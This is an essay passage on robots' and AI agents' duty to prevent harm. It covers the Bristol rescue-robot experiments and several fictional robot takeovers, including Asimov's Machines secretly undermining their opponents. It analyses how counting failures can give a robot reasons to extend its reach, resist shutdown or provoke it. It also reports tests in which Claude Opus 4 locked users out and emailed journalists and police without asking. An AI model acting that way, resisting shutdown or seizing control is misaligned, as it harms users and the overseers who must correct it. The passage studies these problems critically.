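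The comparison just before the harm is more useful for a duty to prevent it, because by the time flames are visible it may be too late for the easiest way to help, turning off the hob. A change in internal activity would show that the model detects something, but not that it would act on it. Moving away is also ambiguous. A robot holding a knife should back away from the person in front of it, but one that backs away from a kitchen fire may be leaving the cook behind. A test of this duty would have to record whether the robot moves towards the hob, the alarm or the cook.

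## Experiments with robots that intervene

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have built robots that move towards a danger to protect someone else. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe the earliest version in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. It was a small wheeled robot that crossed an arena to reach a goal, but left its route if another robot was about to drive into a hole. The other robots, called H and H2, stood in for people. They drove straight ahead and steered away from obstacles, but could not detect the hole. The rescuer drove into their path without pushing them, so that their own obstacle avoidance turned them aside.

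### A simulator inside the control loop

A typical robot controller reads the sensors and picks an action. The Bristol team added a "consequence engine", a simulator that runs alongside the controller and can override its choice. It contains models of the rescuer, the other robots and the arena. Every half second it starts from the robots' current positions and headings, simulates each action the rescuer could take next, and scores the results for each robot.

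The computer's speed limited how many actions the engine could try. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in half a second. The team wanted to look 10 seconds ahead, so the engine could try about 30 actions. In 10 seconds, H travels 0.7 metres and the rescuer at most 1 metre. The team used a grid of 30 destinations around the hole and the goal, some of them inside the hole. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have revealed dangers sooner but halved the number of actions.

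### The rule and the case it misses

Winfield and colleagues explain their decision rule with a simpler example, in which the robot has four possible actions. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |
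| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes its default safe action. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. In the table, the human's score depends on what the robot does, so the robot moves ahead right, even though it could have avoided a collision by standing still.

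The default branch is an ability condition, since equal scores mean that the robot has no influence. But the scores can all be 0, as when a person is strolling well away from the hole, or all be 10, as when a person is at its edge and the robot cannot reach them in time. Under the rule, the robot carries on as normal in both cases. In one laboratory run, when it was too late to reach either H or H2, the rescuer turned round and continued to its goal, which we would think badly of a lifeguard for doing.

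There is a simple repair: if every score for the human is high, the robot should start its fallback duties, such as calling for help. The robots carried a speaker board, but all 30 actions were places to drive to. Adding a shout to the list would have been enough only if the simulator could predict its effect. A call to someone outside the arena would leave every simulated score at 10, so the robot needs a separate instruction to make it.

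The wording also allows the robot to harm itself needlessly. Suppose driving left would make the robot bump into a person (4 for both), driving ahead would drop only the robot into the hole (10 for the robot, 0 for the person), and standing still would be safe for both. The person is not equally safe in all three cases, so the rule requires the action least unsafe for them. Driving into the hole and standing still both satisfy it. The physical robot avoided this problem because it used a weighted sum that also counted danger to itself and distance from its goal. But whoever sets the weights then has to make sure that progress towards the goal can never outweigh somebody's fall.

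### One proxy human, then two

The rescuer avoided the hole in every run when it was alone in the arena. When H headed for the hole, the rescuer intercepted it in every run and then continued to its goal. Winfield recalls in an article for Robohub, a robotics news site, that the team wanted more for their paper than "we built it and it works just fine". They added H2 and started it at the same distance from the hole as H, with both robots facing the hole.

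Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent, which works out at 16 runs with one rescue, 3 with two and 14 with none. Rutkin (2014), writing in *New Scientist*, also reports 14 runs with no rescue and says that the robot wasted its time "fretting over its decision", but the real explanation is more mechanical.

In one failed run, the rescuer had detected danger to both robots by 5.7 seconds after the start, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to reach either. In between, the engine would have run nine or ten times, each time with no memory of its last choice. The two rescues scored almost the same, so a small change in any robot's position could reverse their ranking. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, says that in one run the rescuer could easily have reached H2. He attributes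 the dithering to the engine's half-second cycle, which lets the robot change its decision each time.

The robot's lack of memory is useful when only one person is in danger. The simulator projects H's path as a straight line at constant speed. Real robots don't quite move that way, but starting afresh every half second corrects the error before it grows. To avoid dithering, the robot should therefore keep making fresh predictions but remember which person it chose to save.

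The successes with two proxy humans were largely luck. No two runs started exactly alike, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one proxy first, so the rescuer set off before there was a tie. The 58 per cent success rate depends on how evenly the team balanced the starting positions, and a more exact balance would presumably have lowered it.

### Ways to stop the dithering

The simplest remedy is for the robot to choose one person and stick with them. If it can reach either person in time, this saves at least one in every run, compared with 19 runs out of 33. It can go after the other as soon as the first is safe. But if H turns away from the hole without help, a committed robot will chase someone who is already safe while H2 falls in. The robot should therefore drop its choice when that person is out of danger or out of reach, or when another rescue has become better by a set margin.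 The margin must be large enough to prevent dithering but small enough that the robot still switches when it has good reason to.

Choosing at random, as some of Asimov's later robots do, gives both people an equal chance. The robot has to toss a coin once and remember the result, because if it tosses again every half second, it will keep dithering, changing direction about half the time. It also has to treat near-ties as ties, since noisy measurements almost never produce identical scores. As a result, it will sometimes choose the rescue that was slightly less likely to succeed. An investigator cannot reconstruct the decision unless the robot records the toss.

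A fixed rule, such as helping the nearest person or helping children before adults, is quick and predictable, but someone has to justify the ranking. Winfield and colleagues chose to leave out any such rule because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whether a child comes before an adult. But leaving the rule out was also a decision, and it led to 14 runs in which the robot saved nobody. Few ethical theories, if any, would seem to prefer that result to choosing whom to help with a single coin toss.

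### What the laboratory left out

The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. An external tracking system, rather than the rescuer's own sensors, supplied the positions of the hole and the other robots. The simulator ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. The team had programmed the map of the arena in advance, so the rescuer could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

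These arrangements gave the rescuer almost all the information it needed, so the experiments tested how it chose an action, not whether it could recognise danger. The rescuer succeeded in every trial with one proxy human, which shows that its method of choosing works when it has good information. This is little evidence of how it would perform in a real corridor.

The proxies were also easier to rescue than people. H's program made it turn away from the rescuer, whereas a person might trip over the robot or walk round it. A person may also have a reason for going that way. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, suggest that a robot may need to find out what people want, and how strongly, before it decides whether to intervene. In their example, a household robot checks that a smoker knows the risks and then leaves them alone. The robot has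 time for that conversation because smoking does its damage over years, but it would not have time with someone about to fall into a hole.

### What formal verification adds

Thirty-three runs cover only some of what a robot might do. To examine every case, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the consequence engine as a simpler program and used a model checker, software that explores all possible runs of a program. Besides their conditional guarantee for a robot on a small grid, they obtained a more general result by testing the engine on its own.

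In this test, the engine chose between four unnamed actions. Each action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. Whenever the engine predicted that at least one action would not put a human in the hole, it selected such an action.

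This is close to a formal statement of a duty to do what one can, but it concerns only predicted outcomes. If the simulator is wrong about where H is going, H can fall in even though the theorem holds. The theorem also permits the robot to continue its errand when all four actions are equally hopeless, so it does not require the missing call for help.

The rebuilt engine closes the gap in the wording of the original rule by using the robot's own safety to choose between actions that are equally good for people. For example, the robot will not drive into a hole when standing still is just as good for everyone else.

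Its treatment of ties is more questionable. The engine adds up the harm to all the humans, so if the robot can save only one of two people, both rescues get the same score. The program then favours the person whose rescue leaves the robot closest to its goal. This amounts to the kind of rule for choosing whom to save that the Bristol team had declined to write, though nobody seems to have intended it as an ethical principle.

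The grid model also cannot reproduce the dithering, because its robot can reach any square in a single move and so cannot change its decision partway through a rescue. The physical robot needed several seconds and many decisions to reach someone, which let it change course and fail when a rescue was possible. A proof that rules out dithering would have to cover the whole sequence of decisions, not just each choice separately.

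In their later paper on specifying ethics, Dennis and Fisher describe a program that ranks a robot's possible tasks by all three of Asimov's Laws. They checked every way of ranking two or three tasks and proved that the program breaks the Third Law only when every alternative would break the First or Second. They add that the proof does not show whether the people affected would agree with those priorities.

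### The humanoid version

Winfield (2015) explains in *Towards ethical robots* that the wheeled robots were not ideal for research on interaction with people. The team switched to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, report four experiments. Without orders, the robot avoided a location marked as dangerous, but it went there when ordered to. When a proxy human walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted it, even though this brought the robot closer to the danger than the human was. In the last experiment, the robot had orders to go elsewhere, but it stopped the human first and then carried out the order. The robot therefore followed Asimov's Laws in their order of priority,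 at least in a handful of runs with one human in danger.

This version considered at most five destinations: two marked locations and three points along the human's predicted path. It discarded any that it could not reach before the human did. This ability condition applies before the robot scores its options and saves computing time, but if the robot overestimates the human's speed, it may discard a rescue that would have worked. The robot in the laboratory walked at up to 0.08 metres per second, well above the human's 0.03. The proxy human gave its orders aloud, so these robots could speak, but the options again did not include a spoken warning.

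Vanderelst and Winfield also tried to stop the robot from switching behaviours needlessly. The robot overrides its current behaviour only if the best option scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This filters out noise, but it would work poorly when two people are in equal danger. If both rescues score 0.9, a robot that followed the rule literally would help neither person and keep walking to its own goal. It would be better to compare each option with what the robot is already doing. The robot could then start either rescue, and the margin would keep it from abandoning that rescue for an equally urgent one.

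### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used two NAO robots to play a guessing game. The floor had two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. One robot knew which was which, and the other, standing in for a human, had to guess. The informed robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each action, it predicted where both players would end up and calculated a value for the human, q_h, and a value for itself, q_e. A single line of code then set the total value q:

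- With q = q_h, the robot was helpful. It pointed out the right button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere.
- With q = q_e, it was competitive. It went to the right button itself, whatever the human did.
- With q = −q_h, it was aggressive. It pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the right one.

If the human was already making a mistake, the aggressive robot did nothing. That is deliberate harm through inaction, which the modified Nestors' shortened First Law would have allowed. The ability condition also applies to the aggressive version, because the program intervenes only when its best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, which means it acts only when it can make a difference.

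In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield writes that he is no longer sure the benefits of ethical robots outweigh the risks, as he had thought two years earlier. A manufacturer might exploit its customers, a user might choose dangerous settings, or a hacker might alter the rules of a fleet of driverless cars. He considers hacking the most serious risk, because a robot whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules is especially easy to turn into a weapon. The title of his 2025 talk suggests that he still has these doubts.

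The experiment shows that a program able to calculate how to help someone can also calculate how to harm them. It is less clear how much danger a duty to rescue adds. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go just to avoid hitting them, so a hacker would find much of the necessary software even in a car without that duty. Winfield's point about a few explicit rules is a better argument, but it may be a reason to protect those rules more carefully rather than leave them out.

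As a safeguard, he considers having the robot check its rules with a secure server and operate without them if the check fails. This would stop a hacked robot from using corrupted rules, but it would also stop the robot from rescuing people who rely on it. Those people would need to know at once that it was no longer watching over them.

Winfield (2018) still wants designers to make all robots "implicitly" ethical, meaning built to minimise harm but given no ethical rules to reason with. His example in the 2025 talk is the blunt plastic knife that comes with airline food. The equivalent at the top of a staircase would be a gate. A gate cannot get stuck choosing between actions and has no rules to hack, but it prevents only the accident its designer anticipated.

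No other laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment with two people in danger. In 2025 Winfield said that there were no ethical robots in the real world and probably would not be for some years. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) describes his recent work on standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

Winfield has also helped to stage a mock accident with a robot that has a simpler job and does not have to predict anyone's path or choose between two victims. This assisted-living robot fetches drinks for an older person, reminds them to take their medicine, and calls for help if they stop moving. In the scenario, a neighbour finds the person collapsed on the floor while the robot wanders about, apparently without having called anyone. Volunteers acting as investigators worked out the robot's part in the accident from its data recorder and from witnesses, who were not always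 reliable. The robot can call for help, an option the 2014 rule did not include, but someone still has to check that the call works.

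## Keeping the power to help without taking over

The Bristol robots could not change how much of the arena they could reach or whether they stayed switched on. A robot that works in a building for years may be able to change both, for example by asking for keys to more rooms or letting its battery run flat. Whether it has reason to do either depends on which harms count as failures of its duty.

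### Three ways to count failures

In this invented example, a building has 10 dangers a year, each of which will hurt someone unless the robot prevents it. The robot can reach 4 of them and prevents 90 per cent of those. It can stay as it is, extend its reach to 9 by taking over the doors, lifts and cameras, or switch itself off. The table shows the average number of failures a year, counted in three ways.

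| What counts as a failure | Stay as it is | Extend its reach to 9 | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm | 6.4 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Harms it could have prevented | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Harms within an assigned range of 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

If every harm counts against the robot, it has reason to extend its reach, because it would then prevent 8.1 harms a year instead of 3.6. If only the harms it could have prevented count, it has reason to switch itself off, because a robot that can't prevent anything never fails. Extending its reach would then make its record worse, even though 4.5 fewer people would get hurt each year. The incentive not to look for dangers arises in the same way.

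A robot's assigned range is the set of dangers that people have made it responsible for. If only harms within that range count as failures, the robot gains nothing by extending its reach to the other five dangers, but switching itself off would raise its failures from 0.4 to 4.

In general, let N be the number of dangers, k the number the robot can reach, q the share of those it prevents, and m the number in its assigned range. If the robot covers its assigned dangers first, the total number of harms is N − qk, the number of preventable harms is (1 − q)k, and the number of harms within the assigned range is m − q × min(k, m). As the robot's reach grows, the total falls and the number of preventable harms rises. The number within the assigned range falls until the robot can reach the whole range, then stays level.

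A compromise between counting every harm and counting only preventable ones does not help. If every harm has weight w and preventable harms have weight 1 − w, each extra danger within reach changes the total by 1 − q − w. With q = 0.9, the robot extends its reach as far as it can when w is above 0.1 and switches itself off when w is below 0.1. At exactly 0.1, extending its reach, switching off and staying as it is all score 1, so the robot never has a reason to prefer staying as it is.

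Designers could also count harms that the robot could have prevented if it had kept or obtained the means to do so. This removes the reward for making itself helpless, but also leads the robot to extend its reach. Because the robot could have obtained the means to reach 9 dangers, the count is 5.4 if it stays as it is, 0.9 if it extends its reach and 9 if it switches itself off. Assigning it a range of 9 gives the same figures, but then people have decided that it should cover 9 dangers.

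A robot that never calculates its own failures will not respond to these incentives directly. But a designer who penalises failures during training may unintentionally produce the same behaviour, and a manufacturer has similar incentives if customers compare products by failure rate.

### What an assigned range leaves open

The manufacturer has a reason to limit the dangers a robot is responsible for. A robot responsible for one danger fails 0.1 times a year, which looks four times as safe as a robot responsible for four. The people who live with the remaining dangers should therefore have a say in setting that limit. They also need to know which dangers the robot does not cover, or they may assume it is watching for those too.

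A range can also consist of people instead of places. Clarke quotes a robot in one of Asimov's stories telling someone, "In conflict between your safety and that of another, I must guard yours." The rule is clear, but the other person might object to being given lower priority.

A list of four stairwells becomes incomplete when a builder opens a lift shaft. Assigning the robot "all falls on this floor" would cover the shaft automatically, but its workload could then grow without anyone deciding it should. It might be better for the robot to report the shaft, warn people away from it for a day, and ask a named person whether to add the shaft to its range. If nobody answers, the robot should keep asking, but it should not treat silence as permission to install its own cameras.

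The range limits which dangers the robot handles, but not how it handles them. The robot could reduce its 0.4 failures to zero by permanently locking all four stairwells. The duty therefore also needs limits on the means, such as a rule that the robot may not confine people or block their way for longer than an immediate danger lasts.

The rule for counting harms can also give the robot a reason to prevent or provoke its own shutdown. If a manager switches it off for a year and its count rises to 4, just as if it had switched itself off, it has a reason to keep the manager away from the switch. If harms after an authorised shutdown are excluded, its count falls to zero, and it has a reason to behave so erratically that someone switches it off. Counting 0.4 failures against it for the year in either case removes both incentives, provided that it also expects to fail 0.4 times if it stays on.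 If it expects to fail less often, it will still prefer to stay on.

Suppose a robot is assigned to a corridor, and a metre beyond it a child is climbing over a balcony rail. A shout would stop her. If the robot is responsible only for its assigned range, it is allowed to ignore her, which few people would accept. But a duty to perform every easy rescue would give it a reason not to look at the balcony.

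The robot has less incentive to look away if it needs the same camera for its assigned work. Suppose it would notice an average of one danger a year on the balcony and prevent 90 per cent of them. Looking there adds 0.1 failures a year to its count. If turning the camera away also leaves an assigned stairwell unwatched and adds 0.9 failures a year there, the robot does better to keep looking. A limited duty of easy rescue therefore seems workable. The robot must help with a serious danger it notices while doing its job if it can do so with the means it already has and without leaving the people in its care exposed. It need not search for such dangers, and they do not entitle it to more keys.

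### The duty to stay able

Within its assigned range, a robot also has a duty to make sure, before the need arises, that it can help. It must keep its battery charged, test its sensors and refuse tasks that would leave it unable to do its job.

This duty needs a limit because a robot can always become a little more capable. Without one, the robot might never leave its charger, since a fuller battery could make some future rescue possible. The assigned range can be used to set this limit. Suppose the most demanding rescue in the range uses 6 per cent of the battery, the robot may face two before it can recharge, and returning to the charger uses 3 per cent. The robot needs a reserve of 15 per cent. It can do other work while its charge is above that level, but it should recharge or ask someone to take over before the charge falls below it.

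The same reasoning shows when a robot should refuse a task. In the earlier example, a robot had to look at a stairwell at least once every 3 seconds to warn people in time. If each look takes 1.5 seconds, including the time to turn, the robot can cover two stairwells. With three, it would look at each one every 4.5 seconds and would miss some people. It should refuse the third stairwell before anyone relies on the robot to watch it. If the manager insists, the robot should explain the risk and let the manager choose which stairwell to leave uncovered.

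The duty to stay able to help should cover only the resources people have given the robot. It should not allow the robot to resist repairs, take electricity from a neighbour or copy its software to other machines, even if doing so would make future rescues more likely. The duty should also end when an authorised person takes the robot out of service. Asimov's robots at Hyper Base did not observe this limit when they argued that they should preserve themselves for people who might need them later.

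### Robots that take over

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, four months after "Little Lost Robot", imagines the result of giving robots an unlimited duty to prevent harm. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers from the planet Wing IV. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prime Directive* notes that they insistently give priority to the last part.

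Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, drives through a red light after a bad day at work. The humanoid that stops him explains, without punishing him, that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that there will be no need for police once the humanoids supervise everyone completely. The humanoids then forbid anything that might be dangerous and operate on the brains of people who resist, to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the central brain on Wing IV and fails. The humanoids operate on him too, and Underhill has nothing left to do but sit with folded hands.

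The humanoids not only reach more of the 10 dangers but also reduce the number of dangers by stopping people from doing risky things, a method that the example of the building leaves out. They seem to tolerate almost no risk. Clarke observes that robots in Asimov's stories often cannot act without some risk to a person, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable.

Limiting the duty to harms a robot knows about and can prevent would do little to restrain the humanoids. They all share one brain, which knows what happens on many worlds and never sleeps or forgets. They know about most dangers and can prevent most harms, so the duty would apply almost everywhere. These conditions keep a weak robot's duty small, but the duty grows with the robot's abilities. The more capable a robot is, the more it needs a limit that does not depend on its weakness, such as an assigned range.

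Limiting a robot to an assigned range would not be enough if it could obtain its own assignments. The humanoids offer free trials and ask people to sign over their property, which they describe as a legal formality. When Underhill refuses, they tell him he has no real choice, and the bank soon stops lending to him because of his new competitors. A signature obtained this way is weak evidence of what he wants. People need to be able to refuse a robot's offer to do more and still manage without it.

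Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (June 1950) describes a gentler takeover. In 2052, four huge computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one in each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers small errors in their output. Several people have lost their positions or had their businesses damaged as a result, and all of them have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley thinks the Society is causing the errors by disobeying the Machines' instructions. Susan Calvin argues that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, to quietly weaken anyone who might remove them, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them.

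The Machines follow an unlimited duty to preserve their ability to prevent harm. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that they violate the First Law only for "very small values of 'harm'", and if their predictions are right, that harm seems worthwhile. But nobody can check those predictions, because the Machines hide their plan to avoid resistance. Calvin reassures Byerley that people never controlled their future, since economic and natural forces always shaped it. This is partly true, but the Machines target people who oppose them, which natural forces such as droughts don't do, and people can study droughts and prepare for them.

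In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made the Machines' reasoning explicit as the Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing, so the inaction clause now applies to everyone at once. The first robot to act on the Law, Giskard, cannot be sure that his choice will benefit humanity, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), another robot, Daneel, admits, "In practice, we could never decide." He explains that a person is a concrete object whose injuries a robot can estimate, while humanity is an abstraction.

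Almost any action might slightly change what happens to humanity, so a robot nearly always has some influence, but it almost never has control because it cannot work out which action helps. The Zeroth Law therefore creates a duty that nearly always applies, but a robot can hardly ever be confident of fulfilling it.

Researchers have nevertheless included the Zeroth Law in instructions for real systems. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes versions of the Laws with and without the Zeroth Law among its hand-written constitutions (sets of rules for robots). *Emergent Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to check whether an answer to a question complies with all four Laws. The model can label the answer ethical, non-ethical or neutral, where neutral means that the answer is ambiguous but does not clearly break any Law. The prompt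 has no criteria for when an answer allows humanity to come to harm "by inaction", so that judgment is left to the model.

### Deleting the clause

Roger MacBride Allen's novel *Isaac Asimov's Caliban* (1993) and its sequels try the opposite solution, removing the duty to prevent harm. Their New Law robots still may not injure people. They must cooperate with people but need not obey them, and protecting themselves no longer ranks below following instructions. Under a fourth law, they are to do whatever they like unless it conflicts with the other three. Their designer, Fredda Leving, wants robots to be partners instead of slaves.

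A robot with no duty to prevent harm cannot fail at that duty, whether it stays as it is, extends its reach or switches itself off. It therefore has no duty that would give it a reason to take over the building, but also none that would give it a reason to help, so all 10 dangers may hurt someone. A New Law robot might enjoy rescuing people, but nobody could rely on that. The shortened First Law also doesn't deal with the robot that drops a weight and then decides not to catch it.

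Whether it makes sense to delete the clause depends on the robot's job. A robot vacuum cleaner that only has to avoid tripping people is probably better without a general duty to protect them, but a lifeguard robot at a swimming pool needs one. Giving the lifeguard robot an assigned range keeps the useful part of the clause and removes most of the reason to expand.

### Empowerment instead of Laws

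Another proposal, from *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017), is that a robot should protect people's ability to affect the world. This proposal avoids the word "harm". Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with attempts to define a robot's ethics from the top down.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it later perceives. For one time step, the formula is

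E(r) = max I(S; A | r),

where r is the current state of the world, A is the agent's next action and S is what its sensors will then detect. I is the mutual information between them, which is how much the action reveals about the later sensor reading, in bits. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. The agent does not have to carry out these actions, because empowerment measures what it could do.

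If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct results. A woman who must leave a hall through one of four doors, each leading to a different room, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If someone locks two of the doors, she has 1 bit, and if only one door is unlocked, she has none. Two doors into the same room count as one if she cannot tell afterwards which she used.

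Unreliable actions give a person less empowerment. Suppose two buttons open two different doors, but each opens the wrong door 10 per cent of the time. The person pressing them has about 0.53 bits of empowerment instead of 1. If every button opens each door half the time, she has none, however many buttons there are.

Empowerment is therefore closely related to influence. It is above zero exactly when at least two actions give different probabilities for what the agent later perceives. If the agent calculates empowerment from its own incomplete knowledge, the result is closer to a measure of control. To the robot facing two unmarked gas valves, every action seems equally likely to save the man, so its empowerment over his survival, calculated this way, is zero.

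Salge and Polani match three kinds of empowerment to Asimov's Laws. *Human empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can change what that person perceives, and a robot that protects it would roughly follow the First Law. *Human-to-robot transfer empowerment* measures how much the person's actions can change what the robot perceives, and maintaining it encourages the robot to stay responsive, somewhat as the Second Law does. *Robot empowerment* measures the robot's power over its own surroundings, and preserving it resembles the Third Law. A dead person or a broken robot has zero empowerment, so the method needs no separate penalty for death.

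In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but does not damage the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so that the person can pass. Empowerment falls if the robot stands too close to the person, because it gets in the way. If the robot is far away, its position makes no difference. The robot has no reason to block the laser when the person is not near enough to pass. The robot did not need a rule about lasers, which is an advantage over relying on a list of known dangers.

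In another simulation, a safety system shuts the robot down when it comes near a person. A robot that maximizes only its own empowerment stays away from the person. If it also maximizes transfer empowerment, it moves closer, because at the edge of the shutdown zone the person can control whether the robot moves. Salge and Polani note that the person gains this control only as the robot loses it, and describe control over something shared as a limited resource.

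They also report results from a computer game in which an artificial companion maximised a weighted sum of its own empowerment and the player's. When enemies threatened both of them, the companion saved itself first, because the player could survive a hit, and then killed the enemies. It also avoided standing where the player might shoot it until Guckelsberger and colleagues, who ran the study, had it assume the player would not.

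These are proofs of principle in very simple worlds. To calculate human empowerment, a robot has to identify the person and predict what they can do and perceive. Salge and Polani acknowledge this and say their method is not a complete account of ethical behaviour. The number of possible action sequences also grows so quickly that the robot can look only a short way ahead unless it uses approximations. It might stop someone from falling into a pit, but it would struggle to recognise that a restriction today could prevent environmental damage in 20 years.

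One objection is that empowerment measures a person's options rather than their well-being, so severe pain would not reduce it if the person could still move and perceive as before. The choice of sensors also matters, since a robot that models only where a person can go will protect their mobility and ignore their view or their conversation. People also sometimes give up options on purpose, for instance by having a child or taking a vow of silence. A robot that maximised their empowerment might try to stop them, and so could interfere in their lives much as the humanoids do.

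Still, the humanoids would score badly on this measure, at least in the short term. A man who sits with folded hands can bring about very little, and surgery that makes him content does not restore his options. A robot that protected human empowerment would have a reason to let Underhill drive, but it would also have to weigh the options he would lose in a crash.

The simulations involve only one person at a time, and conflicts between people may be harder to resolve. If two people want to control the same door, giving one full control leaves the other with none. A robot that served one person might increase his empowerment by helping him dominate everyone else. Adding up everyone's empowerment would not favour him from the start, but the total could still rise if he gained more than the others lost.

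Empowerment also does not solve the dilemma about extending control. A robot that maximises human empowerment has no assigned range, so it has a reason to reach more places where it could protect people's options. Salge and Polani suggest that with a long enough time horizon it would also preserve itself to prevent later harm. They think giving one person a scratch might be better than allowing the destruction of every robot on Earth. Most people would probably agree, but the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" use the same argument to justify harming their opponents.

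### AI agents that report people

Developers of AI agents, which are language models that can use software such as email, have had to decide how far these agents should go to prevent harm. In May 2025 Anthropic published safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4. In some simulated workplaces, the model found apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. If it had suitable tools and instructions that encouraged it to take initiative, it often acted without asking, for example by locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful about instructing it to take initiative.

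An instruction to take initiative lets an agent do more without setting a limit. Mistakes are also likely when wrongdoing is rare, just as most of the stairwell robot's alarms were false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one company in 10,000 commits a serious fraud, and that agents detect every fraud but wrongly suspect one in 1,000 of the other companies. They will accuse about ten innocent companies for every guilty one. An agent may also have only the files in front of it, whereas a suspicious employee can ask colleagues what a strange payment was for.

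Developers' published rules now discourage this kind of intervention. OpenAI's 2025 specification for its models tells them not to make enforcing law or morality a goal of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes not causing harm from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address. It tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough. Claude can still raise concerns with the people it works for, or refuse to continue.

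These rules resemble Allen's shortened First Law with some fallback duties added. They make false accusations to outsiders less likely, but they work poorly when the only person the agent can warn is the one committing the fraud. A company could reduce this problem by letting the agent report suspicions about anyone else to a designated person, such as a compliance officer. The officer could check the evidence before accusing anybody, and the agent would not have to choose between keeping quiet and emailing the police.

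## Who is responsible when nobody prevents the harm

A gardener promises to water a neighbour's plants but forgets, and the plants die. Most people would say that they died because the gardener did not water them. But the King of Norway did not water them either, and they would have lived if he had. On a simple test, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Both omissions pass this test. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) discusses this as the selection problem, the difficulty of explaining why people pick out one omission as the cause and ignore the rest.

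A robot's failure to help can be one of many omissions that contribute to a harm. If a woman falls down a stairwell, the robot at the top did not warn her, but neither did a cleaner on the floor below or a courier in the street. There are too many omissions that made a difference for an investigator to list them all.

### Which omissions count as causes

One answer is that an omission is a cause only if the agent was able to act. This rules out people in comas and robots without influence, but not the king, who could have telephoned someone to water the plants, or the neighbours on the gardener's street. Ability to act may be necessary, but it still counts too many people as causes.

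Another answer is that an omission causes harm only if it departs from what normally happens. The gardener waters the plants every day and the king never does, so only the gardener's omission counts. But if the gardener forgets most weeks, forgetting is normal for him, yet the plants still die because he forgot. On this view, a robot whose camera has been failing for months would also stop being a cause of accidents once the failures became routine.

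Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard appeal to norms to distinguish the gardener, who broke a promise, from the king, who did not. These norms need not be moral. *Absence and Abnormality* points out that customs and norms of proper functioning can also count as prescriptive, so the account can apply to machines. A smoke alarm has no obligations, but it is supposed to sound, so its silence can be a cause of a death in a fire. The same paper lists eight experimental publications from 2009 to 2021 that indicate that norms affect which events and absences people regard as causes.

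These experiments show how people choose among causes, but they don't show that causation itself depends on norms. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that the choice of "the" cause had little to do with causation. An investigator can leave that dispute open. But if a robot's silence counts as a cause only because the robot was supposed to speak, nobody can use the fact that its silence caused the fall to prove that it had a duty to speak. The duty has to be established first, for example from the robot's assigned range.

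### Harming someone and failing to benefit them

Asimov's phrase about allowing people to come to harm is ambiguous in a similar way. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask whether it describes causing harm by inaction or only failing to benefit someone. Their own definition of harm compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a chosen default action. If y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome the default action might have led to, and U is how good each outcome is for the person, then

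harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}.

They illustrate it with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Either way, 80 per cent survive. But the first treatment kills nobody, whereas half of the patients the second kills would have recovered untreated. With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

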